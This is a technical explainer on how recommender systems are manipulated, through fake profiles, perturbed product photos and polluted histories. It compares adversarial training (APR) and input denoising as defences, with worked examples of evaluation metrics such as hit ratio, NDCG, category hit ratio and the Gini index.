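# Protecting recommender systems from adversarial manipulation: adversarial training and input denoising compared

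## How recommender systems rank items and how they are attacked

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as products on Amazon, videos on YouTube or films on Netflix. It computes the list from users' clicks, purchases and ratings, and from the photographs and descriptions that sellers supply. A place on the list brings sales or views, so some users and sellers have a reason to supply false data. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) cites press reports on the trade in fakery, including a 2018 New York Times article on sellers of fake YouTube views and a BBC report from the same year that false reviews could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers. Researchers have since found subtler methods, such as moving a product up the list by altering its photo too slightly for a shopper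 to notice.

The two main kinds of defence are adversarial training and input preprocessing. In adversarial training, developers compute the most harmful small changes they can find and train the model on them. Input preprocessing cleans or discards suspect data before the model uses it, without changing the model. Which defence can help against a given attack depends on where the false data enters the ranking calculation, so this section explains that calculation first.

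### How a score comes about

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's taste from the behaviour of other users with similar taste. Its basic data is a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and a mark wherever a user has bought or clicked on an item. Almost all of the table is empty. *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) uses Amazon menswear data with 24,379 users, 7,371 items and 89,020 interactions, or about one mark for every 2,000 cells.

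Matrix factorisation approximates this table with two much smaller ones. Each user $u$ gets a short vector of numbers $\gamma_u$, each item $i$ gets a vector $\gamma_i$ of the same length, and the score is their dot product:

$$\hat{x}_{ui} = \gamma_u^{\top}\gamma_i$$

With two dimensions, a user vector of (0.9, 0.1) and an item vector of (0.8, 0.3) give a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The system sorts the items a user has not yet bought or clicked by this score and shows the top few. Training adjusts the numbers in these vectors, called embeddings, to reproduce the observed behaviour, and nobody assigns meanings to their dimensions.

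The usual training loss is Bayesian Personalized Ranking, or BPR. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, designed it around a difficulty with clicks and purchases, which is that they record only what people wanted. An empty cell may mean dislike, or it may mean that the user never came across the item. If developers fill the empty cells with zeros, a model flexible enough to fit the data exactly will score zero for every item it is later supposed to rank. BPR avoids this by training on comparisons. It takes triples $(u, i, j)$ in which user $u$ chose item $i$ and did not choose item $j$, and asks only that $i$ score above $j$:

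$$L_{\text{BPR}} = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}) + \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\Theta$ is the set of model parameters, and the last term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises large parameter values. Rendle and colleagues reverse the signs and maximise the expression instead. If the two items have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to about 0.05 if the chosen item scores 3 higher than the other, and rises to about 3.05 if it scores 3 lower.

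Ranking depends on the differences between scores, so an attacker only has to make an item score higher than its competitors. A single fake account can also have a surprisingly large effect. An account that clicks 30 items in the menswear catalogue gives the training procedure 30 × 7,341 = 220,230 triples to draw from, each recording that the account prefers one of the 30 to an item it did not click. Training on those triples pulls the vectors of the 30 items towards the account's vector and so towards each other. If real people like 29 of the items and the thirtieth is the attacker's, the vector of the attacker's item moves towards the vectors of those people.

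### Adding photographs to the score

A new item has too few interactions for matrix factorisation to fit its vector. Visual recommenders compensate by using the product photo. The standard model, VBPR (He and McAuley, 2015), works in three steps. First, a feature extractor, which is a neural network already trained to classify ordinary photographs, processes the item's image. Second, the output of one of its last layers becomes a feature vector $f_i$, with 4,096 numbers in the original version. Third, a learned matrix $E$ projects $f_i$ down to about 20 dimensions, so that the model can compute its dot product with a user vector.

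He and McAuley gave each user a separate vector for visual taste and added several bias terms. Later work on attacks and defences often uses a shorter form, as do Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*:

$$\hat{x}_{ui} = \gamma_u^{\top}(\gamma_i + E f_i)$$

The model adds the projected photo features to the item's vector. Developers train $\gamma_u$, $\gamma_i$ and $E$ with the BPR loss and leave the feature extractor unchanged.

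On Amazon womenswear, He and McAuley measured how often a model ranked an item the user had chosen above one the user had not. Guessing would score 0.5. Plain matrix factorisation scored 0.702 and VBPR 0.783. The gap was wider for items with little history, at 0.528 against 0.681. The photo therefore matters most for new and obscure items, and the sellers of such items probably have the most to gain from tampering with it. In the short formula, training barely shapes $\gamma_i$ for an item that nobody has bought, so the item's score depends largely on $E f_i$.

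### Perturbations and how attackers compute them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a model err as much as possible. Random noise of the same size does far less harm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why using a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If each of $n$ inputs moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so individually invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output. With random noise, the positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

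The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The size of a change can be measured in several ways. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, and the $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ. Images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 under $L_\infty$ lets every value move by up to eight steps.

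Three attacks recur throughout the literature.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes an image in one step. It computes whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the model's loss $L$, then changes every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. To steer the model towards a chosen wrong answer, the attacker instead computes the loss for that answer and changes the pixels in the direction that lowers it.

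Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller FGSM steps, clipping the image back to within the budget after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, which is why PGD has become the usual stronger test after FGSM.

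The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that fools the model. It minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $x$ is the input, $\delta$ is the change, $f(x+\delta)$ is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and the weight $c$ is set by a search. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) used this attack to fool networks protected by defensive distillation on 100% of images. That defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

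Adversarial training comes from the same work. On handwritten digits, FGSM raised the error rate of a network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues to 89.4%. When they trained a network of the same kind on both clean and FGSM images, the rate fell to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The 17.9% rate was measured against the same attack used in training, so it is weak evidence of resistance to a stronger one.

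### Where an attacker can get in

Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, divide attacks by timing. Poisoning alters a model's training data, while evasion alters the input to a model that has already been trained. The attacker may want to promote an item, demote one, or make the whole service worse. There are four practical ways to attack a recommender.

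| Entry point | Who could use it | Poisoning or evasion | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pixels | A seller who uploads product photos | Evasion of the feature extractor; also poisoning if the recommender later trains on the altered photo | Promote the seller's own items |
| Injected profiles | Anyone who can open many accounts | Poisoning | Promote or demote chosen items, or degrade the service |
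| A user's own history | Someone who can act through that user's browser or account | Evasion if the model takes recent clicks as input; poisoning once it trains on them | Promote items to that user, or spoil the user's list |
| Item text | A seller who writes titles and descriptions | Evasion of a trained text model; poisoning if the recommender later trains on the text | Promote the seller's own items |

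An attacker can alter the pixels of an item's image. Anelli and colleagues give the example of a competitor who wants a shop to recommend more sandals. Running shoes are much more popular, so the competitor uploads sandal photos with a perturbation that makes the feature extractor classify them as running shoes. Shoppers still see sandals, but the photos' features now resemble those of running shoes, so the sandals gain part of the score that running shoes would get from each user.

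Anelli and colleagues assume an attacker who has every recommendation list and the exact weights of the feature extractor. Access to the weights is plausible, since many visual recommenders use a public network such as ResNet50, and an attacker without the weights can often train a substitute and use it to create a perturbation that also works on the original. Complete recommendation lists are harder to get, but bestseller pages probably reveal enough to choose a popular category. To demote a rival's product through its photo, however, the attacker needs some way to change the rival's listing. Degrading the whole service would require altering photos across much of the catalogue, which few outsiders could do, so experiments that perturb every image are better read as stress tests than as simulations of likely attacks.

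In a profile injection attack, which researchers call shilling, the attacker registers accounts and gives them invented interactions. These have no effect until the operator retrains the system because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, ordinary collaborative filtering cannot serve a new user before an update. Deldjoo and colleagues note that the links between users make a prediction based on many people's behaviour harder to change with one false record, but also allow a successful attack on one user to affect that user's neighbours.

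In a profile pollution attack, an attacker adds false clicks to a genuine user's history. A malicious web page or browser extension could send these clicks from a browser in which the victim is logged in. The attack matters most for recommenders that predict the next click from the last few, because a handful of false clicks makes up a large part of their input. It is laborious, since each victim's account needs its own false clicks, and Zhang and colleagues remark that attack scenarios generally limit the attacker's control over real users' past behavior.

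**Item text.** If a recommender uses titles or descriptions, a seller can manipulate it by editing them. As with photos, this requires no special access. The methods above do not carry over directly, because words cannot be changed in tiny steps the way a pixel's value can move by one step in 255. The attacker has to swap words or add phrases without making the text read oddly.

The attacker does not edit the model's embeddings in any of the four cases, although much of the research perturbs them. Deldjoo and colleagues list 17 works on attacks on recommendation accuracy or defences against them. Eleven perturb the vectors of users and items, two use fake profiles, and four perturb product images or the features computed from them. Researchers perturb the embeddings because these are continuous, whereas user and item identities are discrete, and adding a small number to an ID yields a different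 user, not a slightly altered one. This is a convenient way to test how fragile a model is, but anyone who could write to the embeddings would already control the server and could put any item at the top. Experiments that perturb image features directly call for similar but milder caution, because they can produce features that no plausible photo from a seller would.

### From shilling to gradient attacks

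The first attacks, known as shilling, were made by hand. Deldjoo and colleagues date the research on them to the early 2000s, when services relied on explicit ratings. A typical campaign added fake profiles equal to 1 to 5% of the user base. Each profile contained a top rating for the item to promote and a set of "filler" ratings to make the account look real. The variants differ mainly in the filler. A random attack rates the filler items at random, and an average attack gives each of them its mean rating. A bandwagon attack adds top ratings for very popular items, so that the profile has something in common with many users, and a segment attack adds them for items that one particular audience likes. These attacks require some general knowledge of the catalogue but no knowledge of the model.

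In 2016 Li and colleagues published an attack on matrix-factorisation recommenders that Deldjoo and colleagues count as the first to choose the contents of fake profiles by optimisation. In 2018 He and colleagues applied FGSM, a gradient method from image classification, to the embeddings of a BPR model and proposed Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) as a defence. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) calls APR the pioneering work on adversarial training for recommenders. Tang and colleagues extended the idea to image features in 2019. A year later Di Noia and colleagues perturbed the product photos themselves, as a seller could. More recent attacks generate their images with diffusion models, and *AUV-Fusion* (2025) combines manipulated interactions with manipulated photos, so a defence that covers only one of the two is poorly suited to it.

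Attackers still use the older methods, however. The fake views and fake reviews that the newspapers found are closely related to shilling and don't require gradients.

### Where the two defences act

A recommender processes data in a fixed order. It first receives photos, text and interaction records. An extractor then turns the photos and text into features, and training fits the embeddings. Finally, the trained model scores the items and sorts them by score.

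Preprocessing comes first in this sequence. Denoising replaces an input with a cleaned version. Yin and colleagues do this with a plug-in network that reconstructs the clean photo before it reaches the feature extractor, leaving the original recommender unmodified. Filtering removes whole records before training begins, such as every interaction from an account that looks fake. Yin and colleagues class their denoiser as "robust model construction", a heading that usually covers adversarial training, but it belongs with preprocessing because it acts on the input before the recommender does.

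Adversarial training acts inside the model. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches within the budget for the perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss on a training example $x$ with correct answer $y$. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to keep the average worst-case loss low. If training could make the loss small for every permitted perturbation, no attack within the budget would succeed. In practice, developers can only approximate the inner search, using FGSM or PGD.

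The designer of a recommender also has to choose what $x$ is. If $x$ is the photo, the training hardens the feature extractor and leaves the recommender unchanged. It can also be the feature vector or the embeddings of users and items, or developers can add simulated fake profiles to the training data. The guarantee covers only the kind of perturbation the designer chose. Only an experiment can show whether a model that withstands small shifts in its embeddings also withstands 500 fake accounts.

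## Measuring protection and its cost

An experiment of that kind should begin with a written statement of the threat. Without one, researchers can easily end up testing the attack that their chosen defence happens to handle well.

### Stating the threat

A threat model should specify which data the attacker changes and by how much, what the attacker knows, whether the change comes before or after training, and what the attacker wants. In one testable example, a seller alters the photos of all sandals by at most 8/255 per pixel value, knows the feature extractor's weights, uploads the photos before the next retraining, and wants sandals to fill more places in the top-20 lists.

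The experiment by Anelli and colleagues comes close to this, though some of its smaller design choices probably affected the results. They chose a category to imitate that appeared in the recommendation lists about four times as often as the category to promote. They retrained the recommender on the altered photos, so the attack involved poisoning as well as evasion. They also saved the photos in a lossless format, because JPEG compression can weaken a perturbation. A shop that recompresses every upload would presumably face a weaker attack.

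Yin and colleagues also alter photos with FGSM and PGD, but their attack succeeds if recommendations become less accurate overall, while the sandal seller's succeeds if sandals rise in the rankings. A defence could do well on one test and badly on the other, so the two papers' headline figures aren't comparable.

For fake profiles, the attacker's budget is the number of accounts and the number of clicks each one makes. Zhang and colleagues call a system robust if its performance changes by no more than a chosen tolerance under every perturbation up to a chosen size. Nobody can test every perturbation, so an experiment can prove that a defence fails but can only suggest that it holds. Researchers should also state whether the attacker knows about the defence. Most published tests use an attacker who doesn't, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

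### The four conditions

The test needs four runs: the undefended model on clean data and on attacked data, and the defended model on both. All four should use the same split into training and test data, and preferably several random seeds. For a poisoning attack, each run needs its own trained model. For a pure evasion attack, two trained models are enough, because each can score both clean and attacked inputs.

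Preprocessing has to run on the clean data too, because only that run will show whether a denoiser blurs unaltered photos or a filter removes genuine shoppers who are unusually active. The training data for the attacked runs should include the fake accounts, but the tester should leave those accounts out of the averages because the recommendations they receive don't matter.

Here is an invented example. A shop has four users and ten items, A to J. The bestsellers are A and B, and the attacker wants to promote the sandals H, I and J. The tester has held back one purchase per user, the test item, to see whether the model recommends it. These are the top-3 lists, best item first:

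| User (test item) | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | A, B, E | A, H, I | A, B, E | A, B, H |
| 2 (B) | A, B, H | H, B, I | A, B, E | A, B, H |
| 3 (C) | B, A, I | H, B, A | B, A, H | B, A, H |
| 4 (D) | A, E, D | A, H, D | A, E, B | A, E, B |

Without the defence, sandals take 2 of the 12 places before the attack and 6 after it. With the defence, they take 1 and 3. The attack triples the number of sandals in both cases, but a tester who compared only the two attacked conditions would report that the defence had halved it. The defended model shows fewer sandals to everybody, even when there is no attack, so honest sandal sellers lose exposure. Anelli and colleagues report a similar real case, in which sandals took slightly fewer places on a defended model under attack than on an undefended model without an attack,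 although the attack had doubled their number.

Leaving out only the clean run of the defended model also gives a misleading result. The attack seems to add 1 place to the defended lists and 4 to the undefended ones when both are compared with the undefended baseline of 2 places, so the defence appears to remove 75% of the effect. The attack actually adds 2 places to the defended lists, whose own clean baseline is 1, so the defence removes 50% of the effect.

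Reporting both the extra places and the ratio is useful, because the extra places are closer to what the attacker gains, while the ratio helps distinguish a less sensitive model from one that just ranks the category lower. Zhang and colleagues list Robustness Improvement, a measure of the share of the effect removed, and credit it to Wu and colleagues. The formula in their survey looks misprinted, because its denominator is the difference between the undefended and defended results under attack, which would be zero for a defence that did nothing. The difference between the undefended result under attack and the clean result makes more sense as the denominator.

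### Accuracy, and why it can miss an attack

Let $L_u$ be the list of $K$ items shown to user $u$, $T_u$ the user's held-back items, and $U$ the set of users. The hit ratio is the share of users whose list contains at least one held-back item, and recall is the average share of held-back items that the lists contain:

$$\text{HR@}K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\mathbb{1}[L_u \cap T_u \neq \emptyset] \qquad \text{Recall@}K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{|L_u \cap T_u|}{|T_u|}$$

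The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) points out that the two measures are identical when each user has one test item, which is a common set-up.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also takes the position of a hit into account:

$$\text{NDCG@}K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[i_{u,k}\in T_u]/\log_2(k+1)}{\sum_{k=1}^{\min(K,|T_u|)}1/\log_2(k+1)}$$

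Here $i_{u,k}$ is the item in position $k$ of user $u$'s list. The denominator is the best value the user's list could reach. If a user has only one test item, the score is therefore 1 when that item is in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third.

In the invented shop, the undefended clean model ranks the test items of users 1, 2 and 4 first, second and third, respectively, and misses user 3's. The hit ratio is 0.75 and NDCG is (1 + 0.63 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.53. Both figures are the same after the attack, although sandals now fill half of all places.

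The first problem is that accuracy depends only on where the test items are ranked, so an attack can replace everything else in the lists without lowering accuracy. Real recommenders leave even more room for this than the invented one. In the menswear experiment by Anelli and colleagues, fewer than 2 users in 100 had their test item in the top 20. PGD more than doubled the number of sandals per list while recall went from 0.0127 to 0.0126, so recall and NDCG alone would not have revealed the attack.

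Many papers summarise robustness as the relative change in accuracy, $|M'-M|/M$, where $M$ is the clean value of the measure and $M'$ the attacked one. This formula shares the weakness just described and also discards the sign of the change. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, NDCG fell by 2.9% under attack for an undefended model and rose by 2.8% for one with an adversarial-training defence called PamaCF, so the two look almost equally unstable by this measure. Reporting $M$ and $M'$ themselves is safer.

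### What the attacker gained

The category hit ratio counts the places taken by the set $I_c$ of items that the attacker is promoting:

$$\text{CHR@}K = \frac{1}{|U|\,K}\sum_{u}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[i_{u,k}\in I_c]$$

The category's share of places in the recommendation lists rises from 2/12 = 0.17 to 6/12 = 0.50 without the defence and from 0.08 to 0.25 with it. The tester should fix $I_c$, the set of items in the category, before the attack. Anelli and colleagues define the category by the feature extractor's classification, and recomputing it on the altered photos would remove from the count every sandal now classified as a running shoe. Some values in their tables exceed 1, which is impossible for a share, so the tables appear to report the average number of places per list. Anelli and colleagues add a version weighted by position, like NDCG, for attacks that move items up within the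 lists.

If the attacker promotes a single item, $I_c$ contains only that item. Testers usually pick an unpopular item, whose clean value is close to zero, and Zhang and colleagues note that some papers then don't subtract that value. Skipping the subtraction would be a mistake for a whole category, because its clean value is not negligible.

Mean prediction shift measures the change in the model's scores instead of its lists. For a set $I_T$ of target items it is

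$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{|U|\,|I_T|}\sum_{u}\sum_{i\in I_T}\left(\hat{x}'_{ui}-\hat{x}_{ui}\right)$$

where $\hat{x}_{ui}$ is the score before the attack and $\hat{x}'_{ui}$ the score after it. If item H's scores for the four users go from 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, the shift is 0.5. It can reveal an attack that has not yet pushed an item into any list. But adding 0.5 to every item's score would produce the same shift and change no recommendation. Models also score on different scales, which makes the measure a poor way to compare them.

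The tester can compare each list with the same model's clean list to measure how much the lists changed overall. The Jaccard similarity is the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. User 1's undefended lists contain five different items and share only A, so their similarity is 0.2. The average similarity is 0.43 without the defence and 0.75 with it. By this measure the defence looks useful, even though sandals tripled in both cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend such comparisons as a supplement to accuracy. They also describe rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list but takes longer to compute.

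### What else changed

Beyond-accuracy measures describe the range of items that users see. Item coverage is the number of different items across all users' recommendation lists, $|\bigcup_u L_u|$, or that number divided by the size of the catalogue.

Coverage gives an item shown once the same weight as an item shown to everybody. The Gini index measures how unequally the items share the places. Sort the $n$ catalogue items from least to most recommended, and let $p_j$ be the share of all places that the $j$-th item takes:

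$$G = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j-n-1)\,p_j$$

$G$ is 0 if every item appears equally often and approaches 1 as recommendations concentrate on a few items. In the undefended clean lists, A appears four times, B three times, E twice, D, H and I once each, and the other four items never. This gives $G$ = 70/108 = 0.65.

Some papers report the index as $1-G$, so that a higher value means a more even distribution. Anelli and colleagues seem to do this without mentioning it, since their "gini" is about 0.60 for a model that recommends nearly the whole catalogue and 0.05 for one that recommends about a quarter of it. Readers can quickly tell which version a paper uses by comparing the index with item coverage.

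Expected free discovery (EFD) rewards relevant recommendations of little-known items. If $p(i)$ is item $i$'s share of all interactions in the training data, one common form, averaged over users, is

$$\text{EFD}_u\text{@}K = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(k)\,\mathbb{1}[i_{u,k}\in T_u]\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(i_{u,k})}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(k)}, \qquad d(k)=\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

Before the discount for position, a hit on an item with 1/8 of all clicks counts as 3, and a hit on an item with 1/1024 of all clicks counts as 10. Because only hits count, EFD is zero for every user without one, so a fall in EFD may just mean that accuracy fell. Leaving out the relevance condition makes EFD a purer measure of novelty, but it then gives high scores to obscure items that nobody wants.

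Popularity bias is the tendency to recommend bestsellers even more than their sales would justify. A simple way to track it is the average share of long-tail items in the lists:

$$\text{APLT@}K = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\frac{|L_u \cap I_{\text{tail}}|}{K}$$

*Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) puts the most popular 20% of items in the short head and the rest in the tail, $I_{\text{tail}}$. In the invented shop, this makes A and B the head. A lower APLT means the lists favour bestsellers more.

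These are the results for all four conditions of the invented example:

| Measure | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit ratio and recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| NDCG | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Category hit ratio | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to own clean lists | 1 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Item coverage (of 10) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
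| Gini index (higher = less even) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Long-tail share (APLT) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The difference between the two clean columns shows how the defence worsens recommendations when there is no attack. User 4 no longer gets item D, two items disappear from the lists and the bestsellers gain a place. Without the defence, the attack raises the long-tail share from 0.42 to 0.58 because sandals are long-tail items, so this increase is not an improvement.

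### Ranking against a sample of items

The second trap is a shortcut. Scoring a whole catalogue for every user is slow, so many papers rank the test item against only about 100 randomly drawn items and count a hit if it comes in the top 10 of those. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, show with a small made-up example how badly this can go wrong. Three recommenders rank five test items in a catalogue of 10,000:

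| Recommender | True positions of the five test items | Recall@10, full catalogue | Recall@10, 99 sampled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Only C puts a test item where a user would see it, yet A gets a perfect score on the sample. With $m$ sampled items and a catalogue of $n$, an item in true position $r$ lands on average in position $1 + m(r-1)/(n-1)$ in the sample. For position 100 that is about 2, and a sampled top 10 corresponds roughly to the top 900 of the full catalogue. Averaging over repeated draws doesn't remove this error, because it is a bias. On real MovieLens film ratings, Krichene and Rendle found that sampling made the worst of their recommenders look like the best.

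The consequences are even worse for testing attacks. Suppose an attack moves a sandal from position 500 to position 5 of 10,000. Shoppers would now see it, but the sampled measure would barely change because both positions nearly always fall within the sampled top 10. An attack that moves the sandal from 5,000 to 500 would look very successful on the sampled measure, although the seller would gain nothing.

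If the catalogue is too large to rank in full, Krichene and Rendle suggest converting the sampled position $\tilde r$ back into an estimate of the true one, $1+(n-1)(\tilde r-1)/m$, before computing the measure. This correction helps, but the estimates are coarse (with 99 sampled items out of 10,000, they can only be 1, 102, 203 and so on), and the results vary more from draw to draw. A larger sample brings the results closer to those of a full ranking, according to *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), which advises against any sampling on small datasets. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) defends sampling for catalogues of tens of millions of items, but says that even the best correction may be inaccurate. Most catalogues in research on attacks are far smaller than that, so sampling is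 rarely justified there.

Ranking every item doesn't make accuracy figures trustworthy either, because the held-back purchases are only a small, skewed sample of what users like. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) compared ordinary tests with tests based on much denser feedback. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For lists of 100 films on MovieLens, τ was 0.43 with full ranking and 0.36 with 1,000 items drawn at random. Drawing popular items more often lowered it to 0.18, but did slightly better than the other designs for lists of 10. On KuaiRec, a short-video dataset with feedback from 1,411 users on nearly all of 3,327 videos, τ was negative under every design they tried. They suspect this is partly because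 of how they converted viewing times into ratings.

A small difference in recall between two defences is therefore weak evidence about which one users would prefer. The category hit ratio, item coverage and the Gini index are more reliable because they describe what the recommendation lists contain and don't require held-back purchases.

### Datasets and software

There is no standard benchmark for these measurements. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 50 datasets in the research on robustness, nearly half of which appeared in only one paper. Some researchers also test on their own subset of a large dataset, which makes results hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues recommend widely used datasets and careful subsampling. For software, they point to RecBole, a library of recommender models, and RecAD, a collection of attacks and defences. With any software, a tester should check three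 settings before trusting the output: whether it ranks the full catalogue, whether a higher Gini index means more or less inequality, and whether its averages include the fake accounts.

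## Adversarial training of user and item embeddings

*Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He et al., 2018) introduced APR, which trains a BPR model on perturbed embeddings. Researchers still disagree about whether APR defends against attackers or mainly makes the model more accurate.

### How APR trains a model

APR starts from a model already trained with BPR. He and colleagues trained theirs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) first, because they consider the perturbations useful only once a model starts to overfit. Training then repeats four operations:

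1. Draw a user, an item the user chose and an item the user did not choose.
2. Compute the gradient of the BPR loss with respect to the three embeddings, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Add a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ in that direction to a copy of each embedding.
4. Compute the loss on the original and the perturbed embeddings, multiply the second loss by a weight $\lambda$, and update the original embeddings to reduce the sum.

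As a formula, this is the contest between two optimisations from the first section, with the ordinary loss added:

$$\min_{\Theta}\Big[L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{BPR}}(\Theta+\Delta)\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the perturbed loss, not of the penalty on large parameters in the BPR formula. The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the $L_2$ length of each embedding's perturbation separately. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so APR uses a variant of FGSM that scales the gradient $g$ to length $\varepsilon$ instead of taking its signs, which gives $\Delta = \varepsilon\, g/\lVert g\rVert$.

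Take a user with vector (1, 0.5), a chosen item with vector (0.8, 0.2) and another item with vector (0.6, 0.4). The items score 0.90 and 0.80, so the gap is 0.10 and the BPR loss is 0.644. To keep the arithmetic short, perturb only the user vector, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.5. Its gradient is

$$g_u = -(1-\sigma(0.10))\,(\gamma_i-\gamma_j) = -0.475 \times (0.2,\,-0.2) = (-0.095,\ 0.095)$$

Scaled to length 0.5, this becomes (−0.354, 0.354) and moves the user to about (0.646, 0.854). The chosen item now scores 0.688 and the other item 0.729, so their order has flipped. The gap is −0.041 and the loss is 0.714. With $\lambda$ = 1, the training loss is 0.644 + 0.714 = 1.358.

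The update treats the perturbation as a constant and adjusts all three original vectors. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update widens the ordinary gap from 0.10 to 0.337 and raises the gap under the worst perturbation of the user vector from −0.041 to 0.153. A plain BPR update with twice the learning rate, which moves the vectors about as far, would give gaps of 0.347 and 0.145. APR's ordinary gap is slightly smaller than BPR's, and its worst-case gap is slightly larger. This is because the perturbed user vector puts more weight on the second coordinate, where the other item has the higher value, so the APR update corrects that coordinate more.

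The full method also perturbs the item vectors. In the example, this would lower the gap to −1.00 and raise the loss to 1.31, because a shift of 0.5 is large for vectors of length around 1.

### The original experiments

Xiangnan He and colleagues used three datasets: ratings of businesses on Yelp, saved images on Pinterest and check-ins on Gowalla, a location-sharing network. Each has between 0.7 and 1.5 million interactions. They held back one interaction per user for testing, ranked the full catalogue and measured accuracy on the top 100.

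In tests of an ordinary BPR model on Gowalla, random perturbations of the embeddings with $\varepsilon$ = 0.4 lowered NDCG by 1.6%, while adversarial perturbations of the same size lowered it by 21.2%. The embeddings had 64 dimensions, and a random perturbation in 64 dimensions typically changes the gap between two items' scores by an eighth as much as the worst-case perturbation. It is also as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it.

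With $\varepsilon$ = 1, the share of training pairs that the Gowalla model ordered correctly fell by only 5.1%, yet NDCG on the test items fell by more than half. This is less surprising given that Gowalla has 52,400 items, so the item a user wants drops about 2,600 places if 5% of them overtake it.

They then compared BPR and APR models under adversarial perturbations of three sizes. The figures are relative changes in NDCG:

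| Dataset and model | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, BPR | −26.3% | −53.0% | −78.0% |
| Gowalla, APR | −2.9% | −13.2% | −29.2% |
| Yelp, BPR | −22.1% | −42.7% | −63.8% |
| Yelp, APR | −4.7% | −12.5% | −31.0% |
| Pinterest, BPR | −9.5% | −25.1% | −55.7% |
| Pinterest, APR | −2.6% | −7.2% | −23.4% |

The APR models, which were trained with $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, lose much less at that size. Part of the improvement may come from how the test measures perturbation size. He and colleagues found that APR makes the embeddings longer, so a perturbation of fixed length is smaller relative to them. Doubling every vector in the worked example would leave all rankings unchanged, but the worst perturbation of the user vector would no longer flip the order (the gap would be 0.117 instead of −0.041). Such scaling cannot improve accuracy on new data, as He and colleagues point out,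 but it would improve the figures in this table. A fairer test would set $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of each model's average embedding length.

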